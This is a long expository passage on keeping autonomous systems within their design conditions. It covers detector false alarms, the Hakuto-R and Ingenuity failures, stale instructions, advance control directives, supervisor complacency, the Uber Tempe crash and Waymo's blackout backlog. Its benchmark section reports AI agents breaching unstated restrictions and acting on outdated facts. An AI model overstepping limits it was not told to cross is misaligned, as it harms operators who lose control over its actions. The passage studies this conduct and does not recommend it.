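Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable under certain conditions, including for images whose content and style both clearly differ from the training images. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that would explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that no single limit on the number of examples needed has to cover every case. Lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was still not enough by itself, but detection became learnable if a minimum distance separated them, or if they did not overlap and one of the two distributions was sufficiently smooth.

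A detector can work well for the kinds of departure from design conditions that fit its assumptions, but Fang and colleagues advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere. A developer who supplies a monitor should state which departures it can detect, just as they should state the conditions the system itself was designed for. If an operator is told only that the product "detects unfamiliar conditions", they can't tell which departures it might miss.

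### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks a vehicle once a minute. It raises an alarm in 95% of the minutes outside the design conditions and in 5% of the minutes inside them, and the vehicle is outside for 2% of its operation. In 10,000 minutes this gives:

| Conditions | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside design conditions | 200 | 190 |
| Inside design conditions | 9,800 | 490 |
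| All | 10,000 | 680 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are right, or about 28%. Catching every departure would raise this only to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 80%. If the operator chose routes more carefully, the vehicle would be safer, but each alarm would be less likely to be right. With the vehicle outside its design conditions only 0.2% of the time, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be right.

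A person responsible for this vehicle would get about 33 alarms in an eight-hour shift, of which 9 would be genuine. Investigating them all would mean 24 fruitless interruptions. Someone who has learned that most alarms are false may wait for more evidence before acting, and so respond late to the genuine ones. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce the interruptions, but the monitor will then miss more departures from the design conditions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, points out that a working detector runs at a single threshold, while the popular AUROC score averages over all of them. A buyer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate at the threshold the product will use.

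In the example, the false alarms are worth tolerating only if each correct alarm prevents at least 2.6 times as much harm as each false one causes (490 false alarms divided by 190 correct ones). That condition is easy to meet when a correct alarm prevents a crash and a false one merely stops a slow vehicle in an empty yard. It is much harder to meet in dense traffic, where stopping can itself cause a crash.

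*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for simulated robot arms running OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>. An alarm stopped the arm and reset the task. Even with an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately, false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts would make the resets waste more time than they saved. Failures in these simulations wasted time but hurt nobody, so the limit would be higher for dangerous work. The real monitors passed conventional tests of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was no better than ignoring them in all 15 comparisons that tested this.

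Alarms can also come too late to prevent failure. In 32 of 66 failed attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers found no saved point from which either continuing or a scripted recovery had at least a 50% chance of success.

### When two measurements disagree

A system can compare independent measurements instead of relying on a single model's confidence. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle with two perception models, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A monitor compares their lists of objects and records scenes where they differ, for developers to use in retraining. The comparison detects errors only if the two models fail differently. Thick fog can degrade both, and both may fail on an object missing from both sets of training data. A disagreement also shows only that something is wrong, not which measurement to trust.

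That ambiguity caused Hakuto-R Mission 1, the first lunar lander of the Tokyo company ispace, to crash. The lander got its altitude from sensor measurements and from an estimate that the onboard software calculated using the craft's expected position at each point in the descent. Engineers had added a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the estimate, so that a broken sensor would not disrupt the landing.

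According to ispace (2023), the company changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. *Moon Monday #129* (Mehta) reports from the company's media briefing that ispace had extensively tested landings at the earlier site, on the plains of Lacus Somniorum, and settled on the new one, inside the Atlas crater, only about a month before the December 2022 launch. Engineers ran many landing simulations, but ispace later concluded that these had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route.

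The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km at 00:40 Japan time on April 26, 2023. On its way to the site, it crossed the crater's rim, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground fell away. Mehta reports that the laser rangefinder was working correctly. But the measured altitude now differed from the software's estimate by more than the filter allowed, so the software classified the sensor as faulty, ignored its readings from then on, and continued with the estimated altitude.

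The lander then carried out the rest of its programme almost perfectly. It turned upright and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. At the scheduled landing time, around 1:43, its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes that it then fell freely to the Moon. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 km takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 460 km/h.

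The filter's logic was reasonable for the original site, because over a plain a sudden jump of 3 km almost certainly means a broken sensor. Over a crater rim, however, a working sensor should report such a jump, so the change of site took the lander outside the filter's design conditions. The computer did receive the warning that the estimate was wrong, but treated it as a hardware fault. ispace attributed the loss to the software and named the change of site as a major contributing factor. It said that, as mission operator, it had kept overall responsibility for managing the programme, and it planned to extend its simulations for later missions.

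### Recognising that the purpose no longer applies

A person who knew the lander's route would have considered the crater rim as an explanation for the jump. Software could do the same if it had the terrain map and a rule for using it. Understanding would matter more where nobody had thought to write such a rule, and most where the system works normally but its task no longer serves a purpose. For example, staff might evacuate a hospital ward because of a gas leak nearby while a robot is still assigned to deliver thirty meals there. If the corridors are clear and well lit, the sensors agree, and the robot's confidence in its route is justified, then none of the four monitors has anything to detect, and the robot will deliver the meals to empty beds.

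Given a message about the evacuation, a current general-purpose AI model could very probably infer that the meals should go elsewhere. But it would have to receive the message or recognise the evacuation from the robot's camera images. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of recognition for cars. They gave 2,320 pictures of 232 road features and conditions to four models that handle both images and text. Each picture was chosen to show its subject clearly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 73% of them, and GPT-4o identified 72%. The researchers judged this too low for a car to rely on while driving, but useful for checking routes in advance with human oversight.

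Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now recognise. The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o identified only 40% of the subjects when given a plain list of labels, but 73% when the researchers split the task among five specialist roles with definitions and reasoning steps. Asking it to re-examine its first answers lowered the score to 36%. The best instructions used more than 24,000 tokens (units of text) per picture, in addition to the images, which makes them slow and expensive for a moving vehicle.

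Newer models also have to be consistent, and even the best were not in Google's test of easy questions. A monitor that checks whether a task still serves its purpose would have to make the same kind of judgement on every trip, and the base-rate arithmetic would apply to it too. Because evacuations are rare, a robot that wrongly concluded on one trip in fifty that a ward no longer needed its meals would leave patients unfed far more often than it avoided a pointless delivery.

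## Why do distance and delay separate a system's decisions from what its operator meant?

A robot that delivers meals to an evacuated ward is following an instruction that made sense when its operator gave it. The operator relied on what they knew at that time and place, but the robot acts later and somewhere else, based on what it senses there.

Suppose a forestry company sends a robot into a plantation at eight in the morning to fell the trees marked with orange paint. The manager, in an office 60 km away, believes that the plantation is empty. Four things can separate the robot's work from what the manager meant:

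- The world changes. A school party walks in at ten o'clock.
- The manager cannot see local conditions. One of the marked trees leans over a power line, as it has for years.
- The link is slow or lost. The manager hears about the school party, but the valley has no phone signal.
- Unstated limits are not carried along. The manager would never want a tree dropped into the stream but didn't think to write that down.

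Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A better link would let the manager stop the robot when the children arrive, but it wouldn't help with the stream, because the manager doesn't know there is anything to stop.

### Changed facts and unwritten limits

Two of these causes are easy to study in AI agents, because an experimenter can change a record or delete a sentence and leave everything else the same. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) had agents book clinic appointments in simulated office software. After an agent had seen a session's location, the software changed it without notifying the agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 bookings without help, and in 2 of 16 when the confirmation page included a reminder to check and a link to the original record. When the page showed the new location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

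In another task the agents approved insurance claims, and the payment limit changed after they had read it. Opus 5 looked the limit up again unprompted and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, and nine of ten when the approval page displayed the current policy. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had nothing similar. That may be why Opus 5 checked in one task and not the other, but the tasks differed in other ways and the samples are small.

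Updating a system doesn't always correct its decisions. *LiveGeo* (2026), which tests agents on geographic decisions in a changing world, gave three models every relevant update and found that this alone did not ensure valid decisions. The loss of success grew from 42.1% to 75.0% as the number of unrelated events increased. An operator who forwards everything to a distant system may therefore cause it to miss the update that matters.

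*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle unwritten limits by removing different parts of the instructions from 48 computer tasks. It covers five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. It measures completion, which is whether the agent did the work, and compliance, which is whether it respected the restrictions in the full instructions, such as not opening a protected profile.

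| Instructions | Completed, % | Complied, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5 | 4.7 |

An operator who forgets to state a restriction has to inspect the agent's actions to discover the breach, because the agent finishes the work as often as before. Operators notice a forgotten goal sooner, because without it the work usually doesn't get done. The researchers deliberately supplied tools that led outside the restrictions and scored agents against rules the agents had not seen, so the 4.7% figure does not estimate how often agents break unwritten rules in ordinary offices. The agents could have asked questions but rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to every question asked would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

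Sometimes a system could discover the limit for itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which an agent could find the unstated requirement by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3%. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

### How quickly an instruction goes out of date

The forestry manager's instruction rests on several facts, each of which may change. Suppose that walkers enter the plantation at a rate of 0.03 per hour, that the access track floods at 0.015 per hour, and that the landowner withdraws permission at 0.005 per hour. If the changes are independent, their rates add up to λ = 0.05 per hour. If the rate also stays constant, the chance that all three facts still hold after *t* hours is

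*P*(*t*) = e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

| Hours since the manager last knew the facts | Chance that they all still hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 12 | 55% |
| 24 | 30% |

If the manager checks every four hours and corrects the instruction when something has changed, the chance that the current instruction is still sound never falls below 82%. The robot spends an average of about 2.2 hours a day working from outdated facts, compared with 10 hours if nobody checks. The manager would have to check about once an hour to keep the chance above 95%, and every 12 minutes to keep it above 99%.

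The checks do not make changes any less likely. There is still a 70% chance that something will change during the day, and the robot may fell a tree towards the walkers before the next check. A slow link also weakens each check. If the manager's pictures are two hours old when the robot receives its new instruction, the chance that nothing has changed since they were taken is 90% at that moment and 74% just before the next instruction arrives.

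The formula gives every hour the same risk, but walkers are more likely to appear at noon on Saturday than at midnight. Some changes also happen on schedule. If the felling permit expires at six in the evening, the chance that it is valid drops from 100% to 0% at six, so the expiry time is more useful than an exponential curve. The robot's own activity can also change the facts, as when its noise draws curious people to the site. In war, people respond deliberately, as when tank crews scatter their tanks once they expect an attack.

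An average can also mislead when sites differ. Suppose the company has two plantations, a remote one where facts change at a rate of 0.01 per hour and one beside a town where the rate is 0.09. The average is still 0.05. After 24 hours, an instruction still holds with a probability of 79% at the remote site and 12% beside the town, so 45% of instructions across both sites still hold, not 30%. In the pooled records, the rate of change among instructions that are still valid would fall from 0.05 to about 0.02 per hour, because most of them would be from the remote plantation. This could make instructions seem to become safer with age, though neither site has become safer. With a check every four hours, the probability that an instruction still holds falls to 96% at the remote site and 70% beside the town before each check.

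Researchers have argued over the same ambiguity in a different quantity, the rate at which AI agents make fatal mistakes during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this rate is roughly constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

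*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* = 1 gives a constant rate. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which implies a falling rate. The difference is large away from the middle of the curve. For an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks, a constant rate predicts success on 93% of one-hour tasks and 6% of forty-hour tasks, while *k* = 0.6 predicts 84% and 20%.

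Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a curve cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce exactly the same curve. The two plantations' pooled records have the same problem. Repeated runs of the same task give more information, but they still don't show whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps alone. In four experiments with two models, Zhao found that the models did worse even on the first steps when asked for twice as many. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant loss per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models nearly perfect up to a critical length. An operator who tested such a model only on shorter tasks would have no warning of the cliff.

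### Ingenuity's last flight

Operators with a slow link cannot respond to conditions that change within seconds, as was the case with NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. A radio signal takes between 5 and 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to The Planetary Society's *Ingenuity, NASA's Mars Helicopter*. Pilots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore planned each flight in advance and sent the commands to the Perseverance rover, which relayed them to the helicopter. Nobody could fly it with a joystick or watch a flight in real time, according to NASA JPL's *Mars Helicopter*.

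A flight plan was a list of waypoints, each with a position, a height above the ground, headings and a waiting time. The helicopter had to work out its own position. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how the helicopter's software combined data from motion sensors, an altimeter that measured height 50 times a second, and a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. The software tracked rocks and other features from one picture to the next and used their shifts to calculate the helicopter's movement.

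JPL had designed this system for flat, pebbly ground and for up to five test flights within 30 days, but Ingenuity flew 72 times in almost three years. On Flight 70, on December 22, 2023, it crossed what NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) calls the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand it had flown over. The trade publication SpaceNews, reporting on a briefing by the engineers, says navigation was "starting to struggle" on that flight. On Flight 71, navigation failed badly enough to trigger an emergency landing. The helicopter hit the ground moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the sideways speed JPL had designed it for, but appeared undamaged.

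On January 18, 2024, Ingenuity's pilots had it make a short vertical hop to find out where it had come down. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures, and began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. Most likely, it was moving fast sideways when it hit the slope of a sand ripple, and the sudden tilt put more load on the spinning rotor blades than they could bear. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The team regained contact the next day, but pictures did not reveal the damage until six days after the flight.

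A distress signal sent at 20 seconds would have taken at least five minutes to reach Earth, and the helicopter was down at 32 seconds. Distance explains why nobody could rescue the flight, but not why the helicopter took off over sand. The pilots had pictures of the terrain and warnings from two earlier flights. They had few alternatives, since any flight out of the area would have begun over the same ground, and the helicopter had long outlived its planned mission. The engineers have not ruled out blade wear similar to metal fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, as contributing causes. Their recommendations include navigation that can handle featureless terrain, because no better radio could have removed the delay.

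### Many systems, fast systems and slow systems

Operators can lose touch with autonomous systems for reasons other than physical distance. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) identifies three situations in which this can happen to a military commander. There may be too many systems to follow at once, as with a swarm. A system may act faster than anyone can understand, as when cyber defences respond to an attack. Or it may act so slowly that the commander's attention drifts, as with an underwater vehicle that crosses an ocean at a few knots and rarely does anything.

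Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks whether people could "stand outside of real time" and make their decisions beforehand. The commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts at a speed that suits human thought. They would slow down the cyber defence to examine each decision, speed up the ocean crossing, and run the swarm through many scenarios to see how the results vary. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" covering the period when nobody can intervene.

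The directive would describe the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and risk tolerance. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised. Once deployed, the system would compare its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the actions authorised for those scenarios, and send its records when communications resume. Devitt doesn't claim that this would justify any particular weapon. One of the less controversial uses she suggests is for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

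Part of the idea is already in use, at least for slow systems. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat made by the Australian company Ocius, which sails by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs help avoiding a collision. This handover works only while the boat has a link and can detect that it needs help. The directive is meant for periods without either kind of assistance.

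### Does the medical analogy hold?

Devitt models the proposal on advance care directives, in which people record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Patients began using them in the 1970s to refuse measures such as tube feeding near the end of life. These directives are a precedent for a decision that takes effect later, with grave consequences, when the person who made it can no longer intervene.

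The analogy between a commander's directive and a patient's care directive is most convincing about how people should prepare before signing. A care directive carries more legal weight when the patient understood the options and discussed them repeatedly with medical experts than when it records one casual conversation. Misleading information can undermine the directive. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander who signs after seeing only part of the evidence has not made a free and informed decision and so cannot take full moral responsibility for what follows. A carefully prepared directive would at least be good evidence of what the commander knew and intended.

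The medical precedent is less encouraging as a means of control. Devitt cites a 2020 article by Morrison, which found that care directives were somewhat useful for dementia patients and for elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but also found extensive evidence that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and no conversation covers every combination of illness, prognosis and treatment. Devitt accepts that war is at least as unpredictable, but argues that developers can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind.

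The restriction would help, but even twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations. Suppose a directive covers 98% of the events that call for a decision on a long patrol. If fifty such events occur independently, the chance that the directive covers them all is 36%.

When a patient's situation falls outside a care directive, doctors and a trusted relative can ask what the patient would have wanted. Nobody is there to interpret an advance control directive in this way, and Devitt gives no explicit rule for events it does not cover. In one of her examples, an autonomous vessel on a secret mission passes a stranded boat full of civilians, and helping them would reveal its position. If the directive doesn't mention stranded boats, the vessel will presumably sail on, although the commander might have wanted it to help. Devitt proposes planning for omissions as well as actions,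 but planners can only cover the omissions they think of.

A directive could include a default for situations it doesn't cover, such as stopping or returning home. Stopping may be right for a boat on an empty sea, but a rescue robot that stopped in a narrow tunnel would block the way out. The system would also have to recognise when events had gone beyond the directive, and no detector does that reliably for every kind of change.

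The two kinds of directive also differ in consent. A patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander who signs a directive for a weapon accepts risks mostly on behalf of other people, including civilians who have not agreed to them. Devitt considers the objection that commanders are not putting themselves in danger, and replies that they risk legal responsibility and lasting psychological harm. These risks give commanders a reason to take care, but they don't supply the consent that makes a care directive legitimate.

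### Subordinates and shells

Soldiers sent beyond their commanders' reach also depart from orders, and sometimes their commanders want them to. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. The alternative is the "mission order", which states the aim and leaves the method to the officer on the spot. This example counts against her proposal, because she expects orders to autonomous systems to be more detailed than orders to people, with many more options and decision paths written out.

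A mission order works because a subordinate can infer its purpose. If an officer sends a soldier to destroy a bridge before enemy tanks cross it, the soldier will probably stop if he sees that the tanks have turned back and refugees are using the bridge. AI systems can now make some inferences of this kind, as Opus 5 did when it looked up the insurance limit again. Its failures at the clinic suggest that operators cannot yet rely on this ability, but the difference between people and machines is shrinking.

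A more lasting difference between a soldier and a machine is accountability. The soldier knows that a superior or a court may demand an explanation and impose a punishment, and has reason to think about that before acting. A machine's log can record what it sensed and did, and its developer can retrain it afterwards, but neither holds it to account. If a machine exceeds an order, none of the blame can pass to it, as some may to a human subordinate, so the only people who could be blamed were elsewhere at the time.

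An artillery shell also lands after the decision to fire, but nobody thinks this delay puts it beyond the gunner's control. Conroy (2024), who previously published as Devitt, says in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that most modern weapons involve a gap in space and time between a decision and its effect. She adds that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current conflicts, using AI that did exactly as they asked. Closing the gap between decision and effect would not have prevented those harms.

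A shell usually lands soon after it is fired. If the relevant facts change an average of 0.05 times per hour, the chance of a change during a one-minute flight is about 1 in 1,200, compared with 45% during a twelve-hour search by an autonomous weapon. But a slow missile may fly for hours towards fixed coordinates, so duration cannot be the only difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

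Someone who fires a shell has already decided where it should land and can check beforehand what is there. The operator of a weapon that searches for its own target decides only on a target description and a search area, and the weapon then selects whatever its sensors match to that description. To be sure of the result, the operator would have to know about everything in the area that might produce a match, including things that arrive after launch. Military rules on how long and how widely such a weapon may search are meant to keep that task manageable. Extending a search from one hour to twelve gives the weapon more time to find the tank its operator intended, but also to encounter a tractor that resembles one.

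## Can a human supervisor catch the failure in time?

Operators often guard against unforeseen conditions by appointing a human supervisor. A person can recognise situations that no engineer wrote a rule for, such as an evacuated ward or a crater rim. But to prevent harm, the supervisor must be paying attention, understand the problem and act in time, which is harder when the system nearly always works.

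### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers who regard people as unreliable automate every task they can and leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. Those tasks include dealing with abnormal conditions, often the hardest part of the job.

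Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the supervisor keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Researchers call inadequate monitoring of an automatic system "automation complacency", and it tends to get worse as failures become rarer.

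Skills also fade without use. An experienced controller who has spent years watching an automatic process may have lost the skill to run it by hand, and usually takes over only when something is wrong and the process needs unusual skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never get that experience.

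A supervisor also needs to know what the process has been doing. In plants run by hand, controllers might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until they no longer could.

### How long a driver needs

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to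 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers also typically take far longer than the average, so a car that allows only the average time will give them too little.

Drivers need time to take over and then deal with the problem. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further buffer of 6 seconds, using studies that recommended a total time. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers almost 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds, so it would have to recognise the problem from that far away. Much earlier warnings aren't necessarily better, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss them as false alarms.

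In most of these experiments the driver gets a warning, but a system that doesn't detect that it has left its design conditions gives none. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads from systems that control steering and speed while the driver supervises. They analysed 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers they had recorded from 364 drivers, leaving out those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

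Danger often kept increasing after the driver took over. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, or how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Some of this increase in danger is unavoidable, because the gap keeps shrinking until the driver has braked enough. The recordings include only cases in which the driver took over, so they can't show how often drivers missed a problem.

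Automation also changes where drivers look. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked at the speedometer less often and at a tablet more often when the car drove itself than when they drove. They looked at the tablet even more often during handovers. This effect may be smaller on real roads than theory suggests. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compared a computer model of drivers' attention with eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The model overestimated how much automatic lane-centring changed the length of drivers' glances inside the car.

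### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was both developer and operator of the self-driving system, which it had installed in a Volvo SUV. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as its supervisor. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's changing interpretation of Herzberg:

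| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
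| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car was nominally within its design conditions, since Uber allowed testing at night, the road was dry, and the fleet had driven the mapped route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

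The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over, but the car did not alert her that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its permitted braking force. Its design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

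Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

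Vasquez's attention was therefore the main remaining safeguard. Video showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the impact. Drivers in experiments take close to that long on average to take over after a warning, so an attentive driver would have been likely, but not certain, to succeed.

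Earlier in the same trip, the system had sounded an alert that it was switching itself off, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could respond promptly to an alert, but in the crash she had to notice the failure herself.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of safety drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two employees per car to one, who now had to record events on a tablet as well as watch the road. It seldom reviewed video from the cameras pointed at its safety drivers, yet it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than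 a year, so it had good reason to expect distraction.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame. After reviewing the evidence, Arizona county attorney Polk (2019) wrote in a letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but gave no detailed reasons. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

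Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Authorities said she had been watching a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

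Before the charge, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had used the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) as an example of a broader pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

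Elish found the pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control-room staff shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank, and staff inferred it from another tank, which gave misleading information. Elish makes a related point about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. An autopilot meets certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

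Operators aren't always blamed. When software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. The machine had indicated to the technicians that it had not delivered the dose, and investigators had already identified the fault after months of inquiry when the accidents became public.

Vasquez only partly fits the concept. She had a clear view and working brakes, so she had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island. Looking away for 26 seconds was a serious lapse for someone whose job was to watch the road. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB had found faults throughout the organisation. How much moral blame she deserved also depends on what she knew and could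 control.

### When every car asks at once

Elish notes that Google's self-driving team gave up on sudden handovers to a person in the car because it didn't think it could solve the problem. Waymo, which grew out of that team, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars make their own driving decisions but sometimes send one to remote staff for confirmation. Staff don't have to watch constantly, but a whole fleet depends on the same group of people.

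On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may first request confirmation. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. But so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

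Some invented figures illustrate how quickly such a backlog can grow. A fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 200 requests an hour, and its staff can answer 600. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests in an hour will vary by about 14 either way (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 200). A chance rise to 600 would be 28 standard deviations above the average, so the operator might reasonably think it had far more staff than it needed. Then the lights go out, each car starts asking twice an hour, and demand jumps to 2,000. The backlog grows by 1,400 an hour:

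| Time since the lights went out | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 70 | 7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 700 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,400 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

If demand returned to normal after an hour, staff would need another three and a half hours to clear the backlog. In reality, a stopped car does not send another request while it waits, so the queue could not exceed the number of cars in the fleet. But by the time the queue neared that limit, most of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

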